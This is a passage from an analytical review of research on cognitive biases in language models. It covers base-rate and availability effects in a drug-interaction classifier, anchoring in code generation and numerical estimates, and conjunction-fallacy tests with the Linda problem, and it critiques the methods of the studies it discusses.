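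Thorstad also says that the bias increases with the amount of training data, and Lin and Ng describe it in much the same way. But the score falls by 38 points between 100 and 1,000 examples. The result for 10 examples doesn't fit their description either. The shares of the five labels must add up to 100%, so we can work them out from the scores. After 10 examples, the model answered "negative" 46.3% of the time and "effect" 53.7%, though "effect" covers only about one case in sixteen.

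### The case for following the base rate

Thorstad replies that a model trained on this dataset has learned that most descriptions are negative, and that a rational guesser falls back on that base rate when a new description contains no other information. The surrogate account leads to the same conclusion. A person who had read 25,000 of these descriptions and then saw one with the medical terms blanked out would be sensible to guess "negative".

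Psychologists have usually criticised people for ignoring base rates, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did when they gave Dick an even chance of being an engineer. A model that ignored the base rate in the same way would get a perfect score on Lin and Ng's measure.

A model that answered "negative" at the base rate, 85.2% of the time, would score 65.2. Four of the five results are below that score and one is above it, so they don't fit full use of the base rate or a simple bias that grows with exposure. Thorstad says that, if anything, the models relied on the base rate too little.

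That comparison has its own problem, because Lin and Ng counted only the model's top answer for each sentence. If a sentence contains no information, "negative" is the most likely label, so a rational model should choose it every time and score 80. On sentences drawn at random from the dataset, this strategy would be right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73% for choosing each label at its base rate and 20% for guessing uniformly. Counting only top answers also hides how strong a preference is. A model that gave "negative" a probability of 21% and the other labels slightly less than 20% each would also score 80.

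Some information also remained in the blanked sentences. One of Lin and Ng's examples still says that a drug "competes with" something, which hints at an interaction. Four fifths of the sentences originally described interactions, so a model that picked up such hints would be right to answer "negative" less often than the base rate. If it recognised the original class of every sentence, it would give each label 20% of the time and score zero, just like a model guessing at random.

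There is some sign that this happened. After 1,000 examples, the model labelled 18.7% of the blanked sentences as unspecified interactions, although a random sample of 1,000 would include only about six. The base rate can't explain that, but leftover wording could, since a fifth of the blanked sentences came from that class. Leftover wording may also explain why the score for "negative" dropped so sharply. After 100 examples, the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) for identifying interactions in ordinary sentences was only 12%, so it had perhaps learned little except that "negative" was common. After 1,000, its F1 score was 56%, so it could probably make some use of the remaining words. Checking how many of its answers matched the original labels would test this.

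### Merging the labels

Thorstad has another objection, which applies even if the blanked sentences contain no information. The baseline is 20% only because the dataset splits interactions into four types. With a single label for all of them, the supposedly unbiased rate for "negative" would rise to 50%, though the drugs and sentences would be the same. Philosophers recognise this dependence on how the possibilities are divided as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

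The table shows how much this matters. It gives the share of "negative" answers and how many percentage points that share is from each of three possible baselines, assuming a model with merged labels would call the same sentences negative.

| Training examples | "Negative" answers | From 20% (five labels) | From 50% (two labels) | From 85.2% (base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.3% | +26.3 | −3.7 | −38.9 |
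| 100 | 97.7% | +77.7 | +47.7 | +12.5 |
| 1,000 | 59.7% | +39.7 | +9.7 | −25.5 |
| 10,000 | 67.0% | +47.0 | +17.0 | −18.2 |
| 25,296 | 72.0% | +52.0 | +22.0 | −13.2 |

With two labels, the lean after 10 examples changes direction and the lean after 1,000 shrinks by three quarters. The base rate of negatives, 85.2%, doesn't depend on the number of labels. But it comes from this collection of sentences, and a hospital's records might have a very different one.

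### When following the training data is a mistake

Suppose the wording of a sentence is four times as likely if the drugs interact as if they don't. In Lin and Ng's dataset, where 14.8% of cases are interactions, Bayes' rule puts the probability of an interaction at 41%, so "negative" is the better answer. In a clinic where half of the cases are interactions, the same sentence makes an interaction 80% likely. A model that kept using the 14.8% base rate there would wrongly answer "negative", and its errors would lean in that direction overall. This would be a systematic departure from accuracy that Thorstad's argument doesn't justify.

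Even if a system's probabilities are accurate, "negative" may be the wrong thing to tell a doctor. If missing an interaction is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any pair with more than a 9% chance of interacting. The base rate is 14.8%, so this rule would flag a pair even when the sentence gives no information about it. The objection here is to how the system turns its probabilities into warnings.

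Lin and Ng also report some evidence that the base-rate defence doesn't explain. They trained the model on 2,000 examples of each class, repeating sentences from the four rarer classes so that "negative" was no more common than any other label. When this model misclassified ordinary test sentences about effects, mechanisms or advice, it still chose "negative" most often. Lin and Ng suggest that this is because negative sentences are more varied. If so, the bias is real but isn't caused by the label's frequency, and "availability" is a doubtful name for it. A simpler possible explanation is that a sentence about an interaction resembles a negative one if the model misses the relevant words.

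### Majority labels and common words

The best evidence that such leanings can be errors comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), the source of Lin and Ng's "N/A" test. The paper studied GPT-3 with a few solved examples in the prompt. When a small version of GPT-3 judged whether film reviews were favourable, reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

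They traced this instability to several biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most frequent answer in the prompt. On one test of factual knowledge with four solved examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, when only 24.7% should have. Common-token bias is a tendency to choose words that were frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The model also tended to repeat the last answer in the prompt. After three favourable reviews followed by an unfavourable one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews unfavourable.

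Learning the base rate from the examples might justify some of GPT-3's majority-label bias, though four examples are little evidence of a base rate. It can't justify the last result, where the model heavily favoured the rarer answer, or a preference for "book" that comes from how often people write the word. In the film review test, an even split was the right baseline because favourable and unfavourable reviews were equally common, not because there were two labels.

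Zhao and colleagues corrected the lean by dividing each answer's probability by the probability it received when the input was "N/A". In one case the model rated "N/A" 61.8% favourable. After the correction, a review it rated 60% favourable would count as unfavourable, because 0.60 ÷ 0.618 is less than 0.40 ÷ 0.382. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Better accuracy on real inputs is much stronger evidence of a bias than an uneven response to "N/A".

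"N/A" is not neutral either. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that correcting the model GPT-J with "N/A" left it slightly biased towards one label, and that a longer string of "N/A"s increased the bias, while the same number of random English words did not. Lin and Ng's blanked sentences could contain more than a dozen "N/A"s each. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes another failure, on a task where the model must say whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model tends to say yes, apparently because the two match.

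### A better test

An experimenter could avoid both blank sentences and arbitrary baselines by training two copies of a model on equally large and varied sets of real sentences, one with 85.2% negatives and the other with 50%. Both copies would give probabilities for two labels on the same new sentences. By Bayes' rule, the first copy's odds on "negative" should be (0.852/0.148) ÷ (0.5/0.5), or about 5.8, times the second's for every sentence. A ratio of 15 would show that the model relies too heavily on training frequencies, while a ratio of 2 would show that it relies on them too little.

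Some of the new sentences should state an interaction outright, for example that one drug doubles the blood level of another. If the first copy still labeled these negative while the second got them right, the frequencies in the first copy's training data would be overriding the text. With a current chatbot, the experimenter could also state how common interactions are in the new setting and check whether the chatbot's answers shift by the right amount.

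More information does seem to help on other tests of availability bias. *The Bias is in the Details* varied the amount of detail in its prompts and found that extra context improved models' resistance to the bias by up to 14.9%. We would expect this if models rely on prior expectations when a prompt tells them little, but it doesn't show whether those expectations were reasonable.

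## Anchoring in code and in numerical estimates

Lin and Ng's experiment tested what a model had absorbed from its training data. Anchoring, another of the three heuristics in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, is an effect of something in the question itself. In the best-known demonstration, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The number had no bearing on the answer, but the median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65.

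### An effect with several possible causes

People can also supply their own anchors. To guess when George Washington was first elected president, you might start from 1776, when the United States declared independence, and move forward to allow for the war and the writing of the Constitution. The typical answer is about 1786.5, which is slightly too close to 1776. The correct year is 1789.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the wheel result in the same way, saying that subjects started from the number they saw and didn't adjust far enough. That would be a strange way to reason, since subjects had no reason to start there. *Cognitive bias in large language models* points out that two decades of studies tracing people's reasoning found no evidence of this process in the early experiments. Evidence has since emerged for a few cases like the Washington question, where people choose the starting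 point themselves. For numbers that people are given, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that considering whether the figure could be 65% brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, and that those facts then influence the estimate.

Psychologists came to use "anchoring" for any shift towards a number, whatever its cause, so the word covered very different experiments. Kahneman himself complained about this in a 1995 article with Karen Jacowitz. Thorstad argues that the shift is a bias only if the number is arbitrary or influences the answer more than it should. Buyers who offer more for a house with a higher asking price, for example, are responding to real information about its value.

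Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the size of the shift with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index does not measure accuracy, so someone who gives the same wrong answer both times scores 0.

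### Misleading code

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) looked for anchoring in two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and describes in English what the function should do, with examples of inputs and correct outputs. Tests show whether the model's program works.

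Before each problem, they placed a function that started correctly and then went wrong. One problem was to find the elements that two lists have in common. Its misleading function began with the first few lines of a correct solution, followed by a loop that only printed both lists. The prompt then gave the problem and the same correct lines again, and the model had to continue from there. Codex kept the misleading loop but put sensible code inside it. The resulting program returns every element of the first list, even those missing from the second.

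In another version, the misleading function joined its inputs as text and returned the result. The table shows the percentage of problems that Codex solved. Jones and Steinhardt left out problems whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt, so the number of problems falls from 164 in the first row to 47 in the last.

| Correct lines supplied | No misleading function | Printing loop | Joined inputs |
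|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 34.1% | 32.3% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 29.9% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 38.4% |
| 7 | 70.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 70.2% | 57.4% | 40.4% |

The misleading functions lowered accuracy whenever the prompt supplied at least one correct line. With none, Codex did about as well as before, although Jones and Steinhardt write that the functions consistently lowered accuracy. CodeGen's largest drops in accuracy were similar to Codex's. With eight correct lines, joined inputs cut CodeGen's accuracy from 44.7% to 12.8%.

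Some of this was plain copying. With one correct line, 39.4% of Codex's answers to the printing version were exact copies of the misleading function. Jones and Steinhardt reply that copying doesn't explain everything, because many other answers included the loop, and a few of those even worked. But in six of the printing version's eight settings with at least one correct line, exact copies could account for the whole drop in accuracy. The version with joined inputs is better evidence that Codex was blending the wrong solution into its own, because the drop was larger than the share of exact copies in all eight settings.

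### What produced the errors?

Jones and Steinhardt sometimes describe the models as adjusting their solutions towards the misleading one. Thorstad rightly objects that they have no evidence of adjustment. Their figures suggest a simpler process. Codex used the printing loop in 12.8% of its answers when the misleading function contained no correct lines, and in 60.6% when it contained one correct line. That line appeared twice, just before the loop and again just before the point where Codex began to write. Language models learn that when a passage repeats, whatever followed it the first time will probably follow it again, so Codex may have been continuing the repetition.

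Jones and Steinhardt tried giving the two functions different names, which made little difference, but the repeated lines were still there. Rewriting those lines with different variable names would better test whether repetition caused the errors.

Researchers have since looked inside models for the cause of numerical anchoring. One method, activation patching, copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues that used this method and found effects related to anchoring in relatively shallow layers, which handle early processing. This helps locate the effect, but it doesn't show that the model starts from the anchor and adjusts.

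*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. The effects were mostly in the same direction as in humans, but their size varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to those probabilities. The part containing the anchor did not always contribute more when the anchoring effect was larger, so one cannot assume that the anchor itself explains a shift without checking.

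### Was the misleading code evidence?

Thorstad's second objection is that the misleading functions were relevant, because they looked like correct solutions and contained the start of one. He argues that it was therefore reasonable for the models to use them, and that a critic would have to prove the models relied on them too much. He says Jones and Steinhardt do not try to prove this.

But the correct lines appeared again after the problem, so the misleading function added only the wrong ending. That ending still gives some weak evidence of what the programmer wanted, since whoever wrote it apparently knew how the function should begin. The models also had a description of the task and examples of correct outputs, though. A function that only prints its inputs can't satisfy an example that requires it to return a list. Someone who noticed the conflict would follow the examples, however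 much they trusted the earlier code.

Another of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments, which they present as a test of framing, avoids the issue of relevance. Before each problem, they placed an unrelated function whose body was a single useless line. When that line told the program to stop with a "not implemented" error, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and 91.7% of its answers contained the line.

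Even an empty function might be a good prediction of what comes next in a file because, as Jones and Steinhardt note, programmers who leave one function empty may tend to leave the next one empty too. Codex may therefore have done well at predicting the file. But a user of a programming assistant normally wants the function in the description, and Codex failed to write it. Thorstad's surrogate account supports judging Codex by this stricter standard, because we would expect a human programmer given the same request to write a working function.

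### How far to trust a prompt

Thorstad also argues that the models could reasonably treat their input as relevant, even if it wasn't. Their training data contained programmers' natural mistakes but rarely code planted to mislead. A rational agent with that experience would trust what it read. He compares the models to readers of his own paper, who have no reason to suspect him of subtly lying about the studies he discusses unless they learn that such lies are common.

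By this argument, a model that assumed everyone was honest can be excused for falling for a trick, but it should still have considered that the code might contain an ordinary mistake. Programmers often add a loop that prints the inputs while they look for a bug, and sometimes they forget to remove it.

The presumption has also become weaker since 2022. Developers now ask coding models to repair broken programs, and such a request implies that some of the code is wrong. Coding agents also read web pages, bug reports and downloaded packages written by strangers, where attackers can hide instructions. Thorstad's argument allows for this, since he says that models should not expect manipulation "unless they are trained on manipulative examples". A coding agent has good reason to follow its user's description of the task, but much less reason to follow a comment in a downloaded package.

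But a model that never relied on the surrounding code would be a poor assistant, because it has to match the names and data formats already in use. How much it should rely on that code depends on how often the code is wrong. Suppose that following correct code raises accuracy by 20 percentage points and following faulty code lowers it by 30. Following the code then raises accuracy on average as long as less than 40% of it is faulty. Jones and Steinhardt measured only the loss from faulty code. To find out whether a model relies too much on its input, an experimenter would also have to measure the gain from correct code and estimate how common correct and faulty code are where people use the model.

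### How far an anchor should move an estimate

Overuse is easier to define for numbers. Suppose a model's own estimate for the height of a church tower is 40 metres, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 10 metres. The prompt adds that a guidebook gives the height as 70 metres, and that the guidebook's figures have a standard deviation of 20 metres. If both errors follow a bell curve, are independent and don't lean in either direction, Bayes' rule gives the guidebook this weight:

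weight = 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2

The model should therefore move a fifth of the way from 40 to 70 and answer 46. If it answers 58, it has moved 18 metres instead of 6, and the extra 12 metres count as anchoring bias. An answer of 42 would also be an error, because it would give the guidebook too little weight.

If the guidebook had given 10 metres, the correct answer would have been 34. The correct anchoring index is then (46 − 34) ÷ (70 − 10) = 0.2, the same as the weight. So the correct index can differ from 0, depending on how much information the model already has and where the number comes from, as the table shows.

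| Standard deviation of the model's own estimate | Source of the number | Correct index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | Guidebook | 0.00 |
| 10 metres | Guidebook | 0.20 |
| 20 metres | Guidebook | 0.50 |
| 200 metres | Guidebook | 0.99 |
| Any | Spun wheel | 0.00 |

The hardest part of a real experiment is finding out how uncertain the model is. Asking it for a range might work, but the range could be wrong. It would be safer to put all the necessary information in the prompt, for example by saying that towers in the region average 40 metres with a standard deviation of 10. The correct answer would then follow from the prompt, and the experimenter could vary the guidebook's reliability to see whether the model's answers changed by the right amount.

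### Known and invented quantities

Jones and Steinhardt also tested GPT-3 on 14 questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. In a typical prompt, they stated that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. When the anchors were 50% above or below the true value, GPT-3's estimate moved towards the anchor in 12 of 28 cases, moved away in three and stayed the same in four. The other nine answers were gibberish.

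Unlike the number on a wheel, the statements gave true information about the answer, so it was reasonable for GPT-3 to adjust its estimates somewhat. But 67% of its updated estimates matched the anchor exactly, which is a plain mistake because a river longer than 1,000 miles can't be exactly 1,000 miles long.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for anchoring on real and invented quantities. The test was part of PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that also varies whether the prompt names the experiment. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in every condition. On questions about invented commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less gave the anchor as its estimate. Bose gives a human baseline of about 0.49.

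Bose at first called this pattern mechanical, partly because naming the experiment hardly affected it. The paper now gives equal weight to another reading, that using the anchor was rational because the prompt contained no other information about the invented quantity. The church tower table supports this reading if the number could have been somebody's estimate. In that case, the index should be near 0 when the model has learned the answer and near 1 when it has no information about it. But if the number was plainly random, the index should be 0 in both cases, since even a blind guess shouldn't depend on it.

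Bose also suggests that the model, unlike people, doesn't rely partly on the anchor when it knows something about a quantity. The experiment can't establish this, because it included only facts the model knew and quantities it couldn't know. Anchors could also have shifted the estimates on nearly half of the general-knowledge questions and still left the median at zero. For the invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor in 3% to 4% of cases and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, so it must have had some expectations about what it was estimating.

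### Random numbers and reliable sources

Many experiments don't explain to the model why a number is in the prompt. The prompt in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou, 2024) included a warning that the hints "may or may not be relevant", but also an instruction to make an educated guess "based on the provided information", which encourages models to use the hints. An instruction to ignore the hints would remove that reason to use them. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a 2026 paper by Lou and Sun reports that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even with such an instruction.

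Jhang's own experiment, from November 2026, separates the influence of a number from the influence of its source. It uses 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. In one condition, the prompt says that an unrelated random-number generator produced the number, and asks whether the true value is higher or lower. In the other, the same number comes from a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculates the index from logarithms, so that it measures proportional changes:

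index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For example, if the true value is 1,000, the anchors are 1,500 and about 667. Estimates of 1,100 and 950 would give an index of 0.147 ÷ 0.811, or 0.18.

The table shows the average index for each of four model settings and the share of answers that were correct without an anchor. That share is based on only 20 answers per setting, to a separate set of development questions.

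| Model | Random number | "Reliable" source | Correct without an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |

None of these models' estimates moved much towards the random numbers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so an effect as large as the one seen in people is unlikely. The results for two other models are too uncertain to interpret. Their intervals run from −0.94 to 0.98 for gpt-oss-120b and from −0.23 to 2.23 for the small model Qwen3-8B.

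The low anchoring scores are less impressive given the models' knowledge, because a model that can already answer a question correctly has no reason to change its estimate. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did change their estimates when the same numbers came from a supposedly reliable source. Their answers to at least some of the questions were evidently open to influence, and they treated the reliable source differently from the random one. This is good evidence that those two models don't anchor on random numbers. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting, which hardly responded to either source.

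The two models may even have relied too much on the reliable source. If GPT-6.1 Sol could answer about 80% of the questions correctly and had kept all of those answers, its average index on the rest would have to be above 2, meaning that it overshot the anchors by a wide margin. More probably, it changed some correct answers because a source contradicted them. The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the 20 development answers give only a rough idea of how many questions either model could answer. Changing a correct answer can be reasonable if the source is more reliable than the model's memory. The prompt didn't specify how reliable the source was, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models moved their answers too far toward the anchors.

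Differences in knowledge also complicate comparisons between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), from which Jhang took many of the questions, tested 11 models and found that larger models and models that reason before answering were less affected by anchors. These models may be better at ignoring irrelevant numbers, or they may just have learned more of the answers. Comparing models only on questions where they are equally uncertain would separate these explanations.

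How far an anchor moves a model's estimate should depend on how confident the model is, whether or not it is right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* cites a 2026 study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a less certain estimate should move further. But a model with unjustified confidence will also fail to adjust to a reliable number that could have corrected it, and its anchoring index will be close to zero.

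## The Linda problem and the Asch experiment: when the model may know the test

Bose invented quantities for the anchoring test partly to avoid contamination, where a model's training data contains the test, or a description of it and its usual result. Contamination is hardest to rule out with famous experiments such as the Linda problem (about probability) and the Asch experiment (about conformity).

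### The conjunction rule

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a 31-year-old woman called Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B:

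P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Under the conjunction rule, a combination of two things can't be more probable than either one alone. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are active feminists, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and the probability that she is a bank teller and an active feminist is 4%. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating the combination as more probable.

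Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller. Others suspect that people understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenter, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018). For example, someone who takes the first option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist is comparing 1% with 4%, and is right to choose the second. The review also describes an experiment in which a cash incentive cut the share of people who committed the fallacy from 58% to 33%, so some of the errors probably came from lack of effort.

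Random noise can also make estimates break the rule, as Costello and Watts argued in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). Suppose that the true probability is 10% for the single statement and 9% for the conjunction, and that someone estimates each separately, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimate for the conjunction will be the higher of the two about 41% of the time, even though the errors aren't biased in either direction. But simple noise like this can't break the rule more than half of the time, so it can't explain why a model would choose the conjunction almost every time.

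### Famous questions and edited ones

When Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the original Linda problem, it chose the feminist bank teller. It may have been judging by resemblance or reproducing the usual human answer from accounts of the experiment. A correct answer would have been just as ambiguous, because the same accounts explain why "bank teller" alone is more probable. A model could learn that answer without being able to apply the rule to other cases, so a correct answer could hide a bias.

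In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, which picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev was right all 500 times on the original conjunction problem, but wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%, on an edited version that still compared an occupation with the same occupation plus membership of an activist group.

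Those 1,000 answers concern only two questions, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 answers. It got nine scenarios wrong every time and eleven right every time, and in two others its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first. Imperatrice and colleagues say this doesn't prove Jev had memorised the original problem. The new scenarios also differed in wording, language and how plausible the added detail was, any of which may have affected the answers. But a researcher who had used only the original problem would have wrongly concluded that Jev doesn't commit the conjunction fallacy.

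### Errors that appeared in GPT-3 and vanished in ChatGPT

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid contamination by using new problems, though they didn't test the Linda problem. They gave OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it takes to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days, but it is tempting to say 30. They also asked 50 questions containing a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills.

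The smallest models mostly gave confused or irrelevant answers. Larger models more often gave the wrong answers that the tasks were designed to elicit, and GPT-3-davinci-003 gave them more often than people did. These human-like errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

| | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: tempting answer | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
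| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |

Hagendorff and colleagues considered several explanations. Greater size was unlikely, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further, so the two models were probably about the same size. OpenAI's improved training on human feedback was a more likely explanation. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more answers of the kind they prefer.

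ChatGPT also usually wrote out its working. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but the share of correct answers rose only to 28% because the model made other mistakes. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when they told it to give the shortest possible answer. Written reasoning helped, but it can't account for most of the improvement.

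ChatGPT may also have seen many similar puzzles in training. It couldn't have memorised the answers to new puzzles, but it could have memorised a method for solving them. Every puzzle like the one about the bats is solved by subtracting one from the total time. GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 12% to 92% when the prompt included seven solved examples. A memorised method is a weaker explanation for the results on questions with false assumptions, which are too varied for a single method to work.

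Other researchers doubted that human-like errors were disappearing in general. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 61 problems that included the conjunction fallacy. They argued that the models were coming to share the failures of human common sense as well as its successes.

### Changing "Linda" to "Bob"

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, designed a test of whether a model relies on the familiar words of a problem. They called this reliance token bias, after the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model processes. The test has four steps:

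1. Write 500 new conjunction problems.
2. Give the model each problem twice, once after a solved example about Linda and once after a solved example about a man called Bob.
3. Pair the two answers to each problem, and set aside the pairs in which both are right or both are wrong.
4. In the remaining pairs, count how many answers were right only after Linda and how many were right only after Bob.

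The null hypothesis is that the two kinds of switch are equally likely. A model that applies the conjunction rule but sometimes slips should slip about as often after one example as after the other. If L is the number of problems it gets right only after Linda, and B the number it gets right only after Bob, the test statistic is:

z = (B − L) ÷ √(B + L)

Suppose a model answers 100 problems. It gets 60 right both times, 20 wrong both times, 15 right only after Linda and 5 right only after Bob. Its accuracy is 75% after Linda and 65% after Bob, and z is −10 ÷ √20, or −2.2. If the null hypothesis were true, a split at least this favourable to Linda would occur about 2% of the time.

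The researchers tested nine models, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and rejected the null hypothesis in 16 of the 18 cases. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 22 | −4.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | −5.5 |
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | −15.4 |

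Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models were strongly biased towards the name "Linda". But the two examples they print differ in much more than the name. In one, Bob is an environmentalist, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works for one and also belongs to an environmental group. Both options suit him, so the example lacks the contrast between an unlikely job and a tempting detail that makes the Linda problem instructive.

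The order of the options is a bigger problem. The correct answer comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. According to the paper, it also comes first in four of the five sets of test problems. A model that merely copied the position of the answer in the example would therefore do well after Linda and badly after Bob. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-3, which repeated the last answer in its prompt. To test for a bias towards the name, the researchers would have had to change only the name.

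Another of their experiments is better evidence of a conjunction fallacy. They replaced the tempting detail in each of 400 problems with an irrelevant one. For example, a man devoted to his cultural heritage might work in law enforcement and join cultural preservation groups in one version, and work in law enforcement and learn the ukulele in the other. GPT-4o got 360 of the problems right only with the irrelevant detail, and 5 right only with the tempting one. Someone who judged by resemblance would show the same pattern. When the prompt included three solved examples, GPT-4o got almost everything right in both versions, so it could evidently apply the rule once the examples showed what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

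Not all of the original errors were serious, though. In one problem, Michelle is hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. One option is that she will buy food, and the other adds a reason supplied by another model, such as having nothing to eat at home. The story already gives that reason, so the second option is hardly less probable than the first. A reader could also think the task is to choose the sentence that better continues the story.

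### Rewritten problems and newer models

The same weakness affects a popular substitute for the Linda problem. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café. They asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the second option in 18 of 20 trials, and people chose it in 10 of 20. But a woman who reads in cafés almost certainly likes to read. If she has a 20% chance of being an artist, and 98% of such women like reading, the probabilities are 20% and 19.6%, so the second option is still wrong, but by only 0.4 percentage points.

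Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, put the same question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. No model gave the correct answer in any of the 80 attempts, though Gemini declined to choose in 19 of them. They then replaced suggestive words such as "artist" and "reading" with meaningless codes. GPT-4 got 10 out of 10 right when the prompt described what kind of thing each code stood for, and 1 out of 10 when it didn't. Gemini got 0 out of 10 with the descriptions and 10 out of 10 without them. These erratic results suggest that the models were sensitive to wording in general, not only to words that evoke a stereotype.

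A model that has memorised a famous solution may give it even when it no longer applies. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals but only 74.2% of the easy versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. On 22 of the 97 easy versions, OpenAI's o1 wrongly gave almost exactly the original solution. On a subset of 64 puzzles, every model did better when the researchers moved the easy version to a new setting, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors.

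An experimenter could change the Linda problem in the same way, by asking whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The conjunction rule doesn't apply, because neither option includes the other. The description makes the second option much more plausible, so a model that still chose "bank teller" would probably be reproducing the textbook answer.

Newer models seem to break the conjunction rule less often. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yax and colleagues that found that the conjunction fallacy was reduced in GPT-4. Jhang cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Other effects of presentation have also weakened but not disappeared. In Bessis and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-5.2's ratings of a defendant's guilt still depended on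 the order of the evidence, though less than GPT-4o's did.

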